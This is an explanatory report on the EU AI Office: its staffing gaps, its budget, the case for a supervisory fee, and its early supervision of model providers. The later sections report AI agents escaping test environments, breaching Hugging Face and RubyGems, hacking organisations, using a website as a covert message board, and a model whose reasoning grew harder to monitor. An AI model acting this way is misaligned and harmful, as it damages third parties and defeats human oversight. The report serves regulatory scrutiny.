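The panel has specialists whom the Office would struggle to hire, in areas such as evaluating what models can do, cyberattacks, the security of AI companies and measuring the computing power used in training. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers. The European Commission lists 13 of the 60 members under countries outside the EU, including Canada, the United States, Britain and China, whereas the Office's own employees must be EU citizens.

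The panel's main tasks are to warn the Office about systemic risks and to advise it on classifying and evaluating models. It can also help national authorities. As Christoph notes, the Office can appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation. The panel can respond fairly quickly to events. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting to discuss incidents in which companies lost control of models, whether models are becoming harder to monitor, and AI that improves itself.

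The scientific panel cannot replace permanent staff. Its 60 members serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months, and most work in academia. If each gave the Office two days a month, the total would be 1,440 days a year, or between six and seven full-time posts at 220 working days each. That time would be split among people with different specialities, so employees would still have to organise their work and follow up on it.

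The Commission's check on outside evaluators' recent contracts may further reduce the choice of evaluators, because professional model testers are likely to have worked for an AI provider. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the other members have all published declarations of interest, which makes such links easier to find. Abate, the Office's adviser, was still on the panel's membership list in November 2026, so the two roles are not completely separate.

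The Office can use contractors to add hours, and it planned a €9.08 million tender, in six lots, for technical help with monitoring compliance and assessing risks (Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). But its own staff have to specify what the contractors test and notice when the results are weak. The ECB, which has much more experience with consultants, has been replacing some of them with permanent inspectors.

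### Why hiring is slow

Pay is the most obvious problem. Transformer found recent job advertisements from the Office with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000. EU staff pay very little tax, so they keep more of this than most employees would. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, and a few earn hundreds of millions.

Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer the salaries would be good in almost any other sector. András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, said the Commission has little room to offer more to someone it particularly wants because its pay scales are fixed.

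The type of contract may also put people off. The posts the Commission advertised for the two enforcement units in 2026 were contract positions. Contract staff usually have fixed-term jobs, whereas the Commission's permanent officials can stay until retirement. Fixed terms need not prevent stable supervision, since ECB coordinators lead a bank's team for only three to five years. But they make the Office less attractive to someone who would have to give up a permanent job and move to Brussels.

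Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, says that recruitment also takes several months and that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Uuk is not neutral, and Transformer disclosed that the institute gives money to its publisher. But the long vacancies at the top of the Office support his complaint.

The Office can hire only EU citizens, which excludes most of the specialists at American, British and Chinese companies. It also faces pressure to keep a balance among the EU's 27 nationalities. Baneth thought this was more likely an unspoken political wish than a formal rule.

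Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that the pool of European AI talent is very small. Many of these people have moved to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

The ECB can partly avoid these problems because national supervisors lend it staff. The AI Office has no comparable source of experienced model supervisors. Only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so national authorities have no reason to employ many people to do this.

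### Britain's AI Security Institute

Pay seems to explain only part of the AI Office's slower growth compared with Britain's AI Security Institute, which also cannot match the salaries of the largest AI companies. The Institute is a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Voss put its staff at more than 150 in December 2024. By August 2025 it had about 250, of whom about 90 were technical.

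Petropoulos and Reddel report that within three months of its founding, the British institute had hired people with a combined 50 years of technical experience at leading AI companies. They note that its American counterpart hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety in a similar time. The British institute later recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

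| | AI Office | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | more than 140 (June 2026) | about 250 (August 2025) |
| Technical staff | most of the 40 or so in the AI Safety unit, plus any in other units | about 90 |
| Early funding | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Pay | fixed EU scales | above typical civil service pay |
| Nationality | EU citizens | nearly any, for many technical posts |
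| Power to compel AI companies | yes | no |

According to figures from the Centre for Future Generations, reported by Transformer, Britain started with more than twice as much money, although the two sums may not cover the same period or kinds of work.

The institute's freedom from normal procedures probably helped as much as the money. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it was set up to avoid much of the usual government bureaucracy. At least two people left the Office in Brussels for the institute in 2025, while Grosse-Holz moved from the institute to the Office.

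The comparison is limited because the institute is not a supervisor. It tests models and studies their risks, but Britain has no law like the AI Act that would let it demand documents, order safeguards or impose fines. Its staff do not have to answer complaints about chatbots or build cases that would stand up in court. It relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily.

So the AI Office needs some of the same testers as the institute, as well as lawyers and case handlers. The two may be able to share part of the technical work. Christoph notes that the EU and Britain both belong to an international network that is developing common evaluation methods. This could spare the Office from inventing every test itself.

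### The call for 160 staff

Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for strict enforcement of the AI Act, published the best-known estimate of what the Office needs. Its report found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech business site.

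Christoph's summary of Pour Demain's report gives the recommended figure of 160 but not the calculation behind it. The figure is hard to assess without knowing how many models Pour Demain expects, how often the Office would test them and how much work it would leave to contractors. It is safer to treat it as a campaign target than as a measured requirement.

It also matters which staff the target covers:

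- If it includes both enforcement units, the Office would need 89 more people than it had in July 2026. The posts expected in 2027 would provide about 40 of them and leave about 49 to find by 2030.
- If it includes only people who work on models, the Office is further away. Starting from the 40 or so people in the AI Safety unit, it would have to add about 120, or roughly 27 a year until the end of 2030.

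Neither version looks impossible. The number of people working on enforcement rose by about 41 between December 2024 and July 2026, or about 26 a year. The Office would have to keep up that pace for several more years, with the same pay scales and the same small pool of candidates, and the Commission would have to create the posts.

AI Founders argues that with 36 people the Office can mainly respond to complaints, and that it could realistically enforce the rules systematically with about half of the 160. It offers no evidence for that threshold. The claim about complaints is more plausible, because a small team with many other duties will tend to deal with the most recent problems first.

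Members of the European Parliament have also pressed the Commission on staffing. On 18 May 2026 five MEPs from several political groups, including Voss and Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead on AI, wrote that the Office's resources did not seem to be growing in line with its tasks. After the news about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules.

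Virkkunen's reply to Müller is the closest the Commission has come to a direct answer. She gave the staff numbers and said that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports DG CONNECT and its cybersecurity unit. She added that companies would have to comply with requests for information and access once the enforcement powers took effect in August.

The reply is a reasonable answer to the charge that the Office has no technical staff. It does not show that the Office has enough, because, as Pisonero Hernández reports it, it contains no estimate of the workload. The Commission's decision to seek about 40 more posts suggests that it also considers the two units too small for the work ahead.

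The criticism has continued since enforcement began. In the autumn Voss said enforcement still fell short of what he wanted, and he also blamed the Commission's working methods. In November Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties in the Act depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked for enough capacity to check those declarations, for example how much computing power a company used and whether its evaluation results are correct. For that, the Office would need engineers who can repeat a company's tests, not just more lawyers, and it finds those engineers the hardest to recruit.

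## The AI Office: budget and who pays

The EU budget pays for supervising AI models, because the AI Act charges providers no fee. The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT and draws on several general budget lines, so outsiders can only estimate what it spends on supervision. The two enforcement units probably cost between €9 million and €17 million a year in staff and overheads, excluding any payments to contractors. Large online platforms, by contrast, pay for most of their own supervision at EU level, and the Commission charged them €54.8 million in 2025.

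### Where the money comes from

The Commission pays its officials from its administrative budget. For contract staff and outside services, the AI Office relies heavily on Digital Europe, an EU programme that funds the development and use of digital technology.

The financial statement attached to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the AI Omnibus, shows how this works. It covers only the Office's new tasks: supervising certain AI systems, such as chatbots, and running a regulatory sandbox. The Commission forecast these costs, in millions of euros:

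| Source | 2026 | 2027 | After 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Europe | 3.1 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Commission's administrative budget | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total (may not add up because of rounding) | 4.1 | 7.7 | 8.2 |

The last column presumably shows a yearly amount. The current seven-year EU budget ends in 2027, so the Commission will have to take this money from the next one, which runs from 2028 to 2034.

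The forecast covers 53 full-time equivalents. Five are officials, who account for nearly all of what the administrative budget pays. Digital Europe pays for the other 48, of whom 43 are contract staff and five are experts on loan from national administrations. The total for 2026 is lower because it includes these 48 people for only six months.

The Commission planned to take the Digital Europe money from elsewhere in the same programme. For 2027 it would come from the part that funds AI projects, so enforcement competes for money with support for the AI industry. The Commission justified this on the grounds that the Omnibus would help speed up the development and use of AI in Europe. That justification does not fit the job of investigating AI companies, and it could make the investigators' posts vulnerable if the programme's priorities change.

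These figures date from November 2025, before Parliament and the Council negotiated the final law, which sets no amount.

### What the new posts are for

Only 38 of the 53 posts were meant to be additional. The Office planned to fill the other 15 with existing staff, although the Commission acknowledged that they were already fully occupied with implementing the Act.

The number 38 matches the expansion that Fortune reported in July 2026, so the roughly 40 posts expected in 2027 are probably the ones in the Omnibus forecast, arriving at least six months late. If so, the Commission requested them for AI systems and the sandbox, and none specifically for evaluating models. Model supervision could lose people if some of the 15 reassigned staff come from there.

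The proposal would give the Office substantial new work. It would examine the documentation and training data of high-risk AI systems, and sometimes their source code. It would also handle complaints and serious incidents, and would itself assess some products that need an independent check before they go on sale.

The Commission expects the two kinds of supervision to help each other when the same company makes the chatbot and the model. That seems reasonable, since someone who investigates a chatbot's failures will learn something about the model behind it. But testing a new model for dangerous abilities still requires engineers.

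### A rough estimate of the total

At the Commission's average staff costs for 2025, the 71 people in the two existing enforcement units would cost roughly €9.0 million a year if all were contract staff and €16.9 million if all were officials. An official cost €237,657 that year and a contract employee €126,839, including buildings, IT and social contributions, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), which covers the supervision of online platforms. The lower total is more likely, because the posts advertised for these units in 2026 were contract positions.

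The estimate still includes work on AI products, so supervising models alone costs less. The €46.5 million in early funding that the Centre for Future Generations attributed to the whole Office is an even worse measure of that cost, because most of the Office's units do not supervise companies.

### The €9 million tender

In 2025 the Office sought contractors to help it assess systemic risks. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported the tender in early May. Bids were due by 25 August, and Digital Europe is funding the contract, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

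The notice for the tender, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover one group of risks each:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control over a model;
- harmful manipulation;
- sociotechnical risks, which depend on how people and institutions use the technology.

The contractors for these five lots have similar tasks, though the amount of work varies. They first hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what point the risk becomes too high. They then build new tests that only the Commission can use, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure and a report template so staff can assess different models in the same way.

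For biological risks, a workshop might identify a laboratory step that normally requires years of training. The contractor could then test whether a model gives correct instructions for that step. The Office could also order an "uplift study", which measures how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. The notice lists these studies and adversarial testing as services the Office can request. The contractors also brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards.

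The sixth lot provides software, cloud support and methods for testing models on many kinds of tasks. It focuses on models that act as agents, carrying out a series of steps with software tools.

The private tests are probably the most valuable part. A company can train its model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, and the score is then a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. With its own tests, the Office would depend less on the provider's evidence. The standard procedure could also make different companies' results comparable, as common reporting templates do for banks.

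But €9.08 million is a modest sum for all this work. It averages €1.5 million per lot over the whole contract, enough to employ about 12 contract staff for a year at the Commission's 2025 rates. Specialist firms may well charge more per person.

The notice names no winning bidders and sets no delivery dates. Even if the Commission had chosen the contractors on the day bids closed, they would have had only about eleven months before the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Evaluating the bids and signing contracts must have taken some of that time. Tests that require workshops, development and trial runs may therefore have arrived after enforcement began.

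Outside help also creates a risk of bias. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) warns that regulators without their own technical staff may rely on experts with undisclosed ties to the companies under scrutiny. The AI Act's implementing rules partly address this by requiring a check on evaluators' recent contracts. A contractor that designs the tests or sets the risk thresholds could have as much influence as one that runs an evaluation, so it should face the same check.

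### How online platforms pay for their supervision

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is the closest precedent for charging AI providers. Under the DSA, the Commission supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and their providers pay a yearly fee. DG CONNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, does most of this work, so the fee supports other staff in that department.

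The European Commission's delegated regulation of 2023 sets out the calculation, and the explanatory text by the European Commission (2023) describes the cap:

1. The Commission estimates what the supervision will cost in the following year.
2. It divides this by the number of designated services, taking account of any that were designated for only part of the year. The result is a basic amount for each service.
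3. It adjusts the basic amount in proportion to the service's monthly users in the EU.
4. It limits each provider's total fee to 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year.

If the estimated cost were €50 million and there were 25 services, the basic amount would be €2 million. A service with twice the average number of users would owe about €4 million. If its provider had a net income of €2 billion, the cap would reduce this to €1 million. A provider that made a loss would pay nothing, however many users it had.

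Meta expected to pay about €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Under the cap, a company can owe that much only if its net income is at least €22 billion.

The Commission can spend the fees only on supervising these services. It charges them in advance, whereas the ECB bases its fees on actual costs. If the Commission collects too much, it deducts the surplus from a later year's charge.

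| Costs covered | Charged in | Estimated costs | Fees | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2024 | €58.2 million | €58.2 million | €42.6 million |
| 2026 | 2025 | | €54.8 million | |
| 2027 | 2026 | €58.5 million | €42.9 million (planned) | |

The last row comes from the European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026). The planned fees are lower than the estimated costs because €15.7 million was left over from 2025.

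### Money that the Commission could not spend

The surplus was 27% of what the Commission had planned to spend in 2025. About half of it was unspent money for staff. The Commission recruited 80 people for DSA work that year, but later than planned, so the fee paid for only about 138 full-time equivalents on average, 92 of them contract staff. Euronews reported that hiring had also taken longer than expected the year before.

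A fee alone might not fix the AI Office's staff shortage. The DSA team had the money and still could not hire on schedule, and the AI Office also struggles to recruit.

The fee may still have made it easier to plan for growth. The Commission wants 270 full-time equivalents for DSA supervision in 2027, almost twice the 2025 average. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest digital companies, has no supervisory fee, and Zenner and Koomen put its staffing shortfall at 76%. In July 2025 Virkkunen said there was no proposal for such a fee, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*. The contrast suggests that a fee helps, but the two laws also differ in their workload and in the number of companies they cover.

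In 2025 the DSA team spent about €21 million on staff and about the same on tools and outside support, including €5 million for expertise from the EU's intellectual property office and €1 million for the Commission's research centre on algorithms. Nine contracts for technical support, on subjects such as financial scams and the protection of minors, cost another €3.5 million. The ordinary EU budget paid a separate €3.6 million for related work, such as general guidance, because the fee can't be used for it.

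One AI company, OpenAI, now falls under this system because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT had 159 million users in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining VLOSE*). OpenAI will have to pay the DSA fee if it has enough net income, but the AI Office cannot use that money to check OpenAI's models under the AI Act.

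### The fee in court

Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, for 2023. The EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) explains that the Commission had estimated user numbers with data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. The companies also complained that the system burdened profitable firms and spared loss-making rivals with many users, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*.

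On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions for both companies, on grounds narrower than their complaints. It held that the method for counting users was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it in a delegated act, a general rule that Parliament and the Council can block. The Commission had instead attached the method to its decisions on individual companies.

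The judges found no error in the duty to pay. They kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final so that the Commission could correct the procedure (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, press release, 2025). They did not decide whether the outside data were good enough (Tar and Newman, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, 2025).

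The Commission appealed in the Meta case on 20 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. Brandstätter (2025), in *Meta, TikTok facing EU Commission appeal against supervisory fee court ruling*, confirms that the appeal covers TikTok too. The judgments are not final while the appeals continue, so the 12-month period has not started. In February 2026 the Commission gave the new counting method a lower priority, according to Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers*.

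By March 2026 eleven cases about the fee were pending, including the two under appeal. Google, Amazon, Zalando and the adult site Stripchat had also sued. Six of the eleven cases concerned fees set in 2025, so the number of disputes was growing. The litigation has taken up the Commission's time and created legal work, but it has not interrupted the Commission's income so far, since every provider paid its 2025 fee on time.

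### The case for charging AI providers

The simplest argument for a fee is that the companies that create the work should pay for it. If ten more systemic-risk models came onto the market, the fee could rise with the extra work. The Commission now has to find more money in the general budget or take it from other AI programmes.

The cost would be tiny for the largest providers. At the DSA team's average cost of about €153,000 per post, the 71 people in the AI Office's enforcement units would cost about €11 million a year. Spending the same amount on tools and contractors would bring the total to €22 million. Christoph's estimate of the maximum fine for Alphabet implies a yearly turnover of more than €300 billion. Even if Alphabet paid the whole bill alone, it would be less than 0.01% of its turnover.

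Fees can also protect a supervisor from political pressure exerted through its budget. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a paper by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, makes this argument for independent agencies and cites two that collect fees, the EU's securities markets authority and its new anti-money laundering authority. The protection would be weaker for the AI Office, because the Commission would still control its posts and its most important decisions. Even with fee income, the ECB's Governing Council limited the number of supervisors.

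The clearest practical benefit of a fee might be better accounts. The DSA requires the Commission to report every year on what supervision costs and how much it charged, so the public can see that the DSA team spent €150,000 on travel. For the AI Office, the public has to guess even the total spending on supervision. Parliament could demand similar accounts without introducing a fee, but companies that receive a bill have a strong reason to check it.

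### The case against

A badly designed fee could hurt smaller developers. If ten providers split a €22 million bill equally, each would owe €2.2 million, which is 2.2% of turnover for a hypothetical company with a turnover of €100 million. If they instead paid in proportion to turnover, and the ten had a combined turnover of €1,000 billion, the same company would owe only €2,200. The burden on smaller developers therefore depends mostly on the formula, and legislators could also exempt the smallest firms.

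Choosing the formula would be harder. The DSA's fee cap, which is based on net income, suits established companies, but an AI company that invests heavily may make losses for years while developing some of the most capable models. Counting users has already led to lawsuits, and it would be even harder for models that other companies build into their products.

Turnover looks like a better basis. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already uses it to set fees for major technology suppliers to financial firms. Those fees depend on what a supplier earns in the EU from the relevant services, according to the preamble on Springlex, a site that reproduces EU law. For AI, legislators would have to decide how much of a search engine's revenue comes from the model inside it, and what to charge a company that gives its model away. A minimum fee could help in the second case. Writing the method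 into the law from the start would avoid the mistake the General Court found in the DSA fee.

Dependence on the industry is a more serious concern. Because there are only a few providers, one or two could end up paying most of the fees and object loudly whenever the Office wanted to expand. A compulsory fee set by law limits this danger, because a company can't withhold payment to punish its supervisor. But if a large provider left the EU market, the others would have to pay more or the budget would shrink. That risk would be smaller if the EU budget guaranteed a basic level of staff and the fee paid for additional evaluations.

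A fee could also provoke the US government, since many of the leading providers are American. Bruegel notes that the Commission suspended work on an EU-wide digital levy in July 2021 under US pressure. The DSA fee is a counterexample, since European and Chinese companies also pay it and it covers only the cost of supervision. Mistral, which is French, would also pay an AI fee, though its share would probably be small.

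The most immediate obstacle to funding AI Office posts from fees is legal, because Parliament and the Council would have to amend the AI Act. They amended it in July 2026, but the financial statement for that reform listed no posts paid from fees.

The next EU budget could reopen the question. Zenner and Koomen propose turning an existing EU executive agency for health and digital programmes into a Digital Enforcement Agency between 2028 and 2034. It would have powers over providers of general-purpose models. The proposal avoids creating a new body, partly because member states are reluctant to pay for one. Zenner runs Voss's parliamentary office, according to Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026).

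Bruegel recommends an independent agency for the DSA but considers it too early for one for the AI Act, because the rules are still changing and the Commission would lose experts it needs to revise them. The Act requires the Commission to assess by 2029 whether an agency is necessary. A fee could be introduced sooner, since the DSA fee already pays for supervisors inside the Commission, but it would help more once the AI Office can recruit fast enough to spend the money.

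## How the AI Office has supervised so far

By early December 2026, the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies and had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped during tests. It had not announced any evaluation of a model under Article 92, any formal case against a model provider or any fine. Since August 2025, it has dealt with providers of systemic-risk models mostly through informal talks and documents the providers write themselves.

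### Informal talks

Providers had to follow the rules for a year before the Commission could enforce them. The AI Office spent that year supporting implementation, receiving information and holding technical compliance dialogues, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the blog of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In these dialogues, staff ask a provider how it assesses and reduces systemic risks and try to get it to improve. The European Commission said before August 2026 that the Office would "continue and, if anything, intensify" the dialogues once its formal powers took effect.

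The Commission does not seem to have published which companies take part in the dialogues, how often they meet the Office or what they have changed as a result. One of the few public figures comes from a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who mentioned four or five meetings with Anthropic on 11 May 2026 (Landauro (2026), in *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models*). It is unclear how many were compliance dialogues.

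A lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU calls the Office's approach before August "very cooperative" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). This helps a small supervisor because staff can raise a concern while a company is still preparing a model, without having to draft a request that would stand up in court. The company may also speak more freely.

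The fines for incomplete or misleading answers apply to formal requests, so a provider risks little by giving a vague answer in a dialogue. ECB supervisors also do much of their work in meetings, but they can compare what managers tell them with standardised data and inspectors' findings.

### The documents behind the talks

Providers that signed the Code of Practice send the AI Office three main kinds of documents about safety and security:

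| Document | When the Office gets it | Main contents | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within five working days of the company adopting or updating it | How the company assesses systemic risks, its risk levels and who is responsible | Where each risk level begins and how much risk is acceptable |
| Model report | Normally by the model's release | A description of the model, test results, safeguards and the reasons for going ahead | How to run and interpret the tests, and whether the results justify a release |
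| Incident report | Two to 15 days after the provider learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm | Dates, damage, the chain of events and the company's response | Whether an event is a serious incident, and what caused it |

The Code names the steps at which a provider must disclose something, but *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) criticises it for leaving the provider to judge what is relevant and how to describe it. Even when providers must justify a decision, such as their criteria for acceptable risk, they have a lot of freedom over how much justification to give.

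One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have helped had it not refused. Suppose testers ask a model 100 dangerous questions, and it answers 30 correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 50. Its score is 80% by OpenAI's method but 30% if refusals count as failures.

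OpenAI's choice is cautious because it makes the model look more dangerous. Another company could choose differently, and the AI Office would have to notice the difference before comparing the two companies' scores.

The same system card reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its developers intended) as the main safeguard. Better tests would not settle whether that was acceptable. The company still makes such choices itself, even though its system cards are public and its confidential model reports may explain the choices more fully.

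Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of the points at which providers make these judgements. Each provider would then have to explain its decision at each one. This would make companies easier to compare, but it would not show whether their test results were correct.

Incident reports depend even more on the provider, since the Office may not otherwise know that anything happened. On 5 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki, a website in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German trade site.

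The date matters because the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. Cornelißen, citing The Next Web, writes that OpenAI's leadership had known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it. OpenAI may have told the Commission promptly, so outsiders can't tell whether it broke the rule. Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the provider plans to do.

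### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. The EU tried for months to get access, and Anthropic agreed in June (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission had no power to demand access before August.

The talks went slowly. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP). On 11 May Regnier said the Commission's meetings with Anthropic had not yet covered access to its models. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered access to a new model.

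The Commission had not decided who would use OpenAI's offer. Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and DG CONNECT as candidates (The Decoder). This suggests that nine months after the duties for new models began to apply, the EU had no settled arrangement for testing a frontier model that a company offered.

Anthropic had already offered ENISA access to Mythos when Commissioner Henna Virkkunen answered Parliament's question about the EU's technical capacity. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen cited ENISA's support and the powers due in August, but did not mention any tests that the Office had run itself.

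ENISA had access to a newer version, Mythos 5, by 10 September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). It is unclear whether ENISA tested the original Preview version.

US policy may explain part of the delay. In June the US government temporarily made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5, and at a hearing on 14 July MEPs questioned the company about American control over access to frontier models (White). But the US had lifted its restrictions by the start of July, so at least two months of the delay had some other cause.

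ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra in September. In October, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, confirmed that they were testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). Anyone can download an open-weight model, so testers don't need the developer's help.

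ENISA's tests give the EU some evidence that doesn't come from the providers. But ENISA works on cybersecurity and does not enforce the AI Act's rules for models. Its tests could show how well Mythos attacks a computer network without showing whether Anthropic's risk assessment meets Article 55. The AI Office probably learns little from them about biological risks or manipulation.

Voluntary access can be uncertain, as Anthropic's cooperation with Britain shows. Martino Lena notes that the company did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to a later version, Mythos 5.1, before releasing it. The AI Office can now demand access, and the prospect of that power may have helped the EU in its talks with Anthropic. There is no public sign that the Office has used the power.

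### The incidents before the first requests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later Anthropic said that its Claude models had hacked three other organisations during cybersecurity tests.

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the AI agent hacks before these became public, and that the Commission might follow up "more formally" (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The MEP Brando Benifei said that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

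The officials were better placed to know what the companies had told the Commission, though they did not say how much earlier they had heard. Benifei may have been describing how Parliament and the public found out. In both accounts the news came from the companies, and nobody has suggested that the AI Office discovered either breach itself.

### Two sets of questions in August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler. It titled them "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thinks understated their importance. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

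In an interview two days later, Virkkunen described two separate sets of questions (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). One covered safety and security and went to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked about:

- cybersecurity and the physical protection of infrastructure, including how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model;
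- how much access companies give to outside evaluators;
- what companies do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how companies monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Office did not send this set of requests to every such developer, because it had already been in close contact with some of them for months. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Regnier later said the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal talks with the Office. In mid-September the Commission still would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

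The other set dealt with copyright and went to more than 30 companies. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The Office wrote to companies that had not published this summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counts more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia for the requests as a whole. Euractiv gives that number for the copyright questions. Some companies probably received both sets of questions, but it would be wrong to conclude that more than 30 had to explain how they protect their models.

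The August requests covered more than the summer's incidents. A company without any known incident could still have to explain how it works with outside evaluators, so the Office was checking some companies' general practices. The timing suggests that the incidents influenced when the Office sent the requests. Borak also mentions an incident involving a Meta model.

Each request had to include a deadline, but the August deadlines do not seem to be public. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv. The Commission has not announced any such fine and does not seem to have published what it learned from the August replies.

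### The follow-up with OpenAI and Anthropic

In September, the public learned of the DseWiki episode and of an attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Researchers published details of the RubyGems attack on 11 September, four months after it happened in May. Cornelißen doesn't report whether OpenAI had told the Commission earlier.

On the same day, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and noted that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Nothing suggests a recall was close, since the Commission had not yet confirmed sending either company a formal request.

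On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. By then, about ten weeks had passed since the companies disclosed the July incidents. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews.

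This is the clearest public example of the Office moving from informal talks to using its formal powers. It also shows a weakness in holding back formal questions because a company is already talking to the Office. Close contact had not given the Office enough information about two of the most serious known incidents.

After its special meeting on 9 October, the scientific panel contributed questions to the requests. The Office asked the companies to describe every case in which a model had escaped its containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). In November Uuk summarised a report saying that the Commission had asked for more details, including about signs that new models are harder to monitor. It is unclear whether the report described a new round of requests or gave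 a fuller account of the October one.

Asking about every escape was sensible because the RubyGems attack had taken four months to become public. But a provider can report only the escapes it has noticed, and it may define an escape narrowly. To check the answer, the Office would need records from the provider's systems, reports from victims, or staff who can try to reproduce what happened.

### Does the AI Act cover a failed test?

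The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so that developers can experiment without following the rules for finished products. Both July incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act against the companies.

However, Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission could argue that a provider fails to mitigate such a risk if its test environment lets a model reach the internet. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

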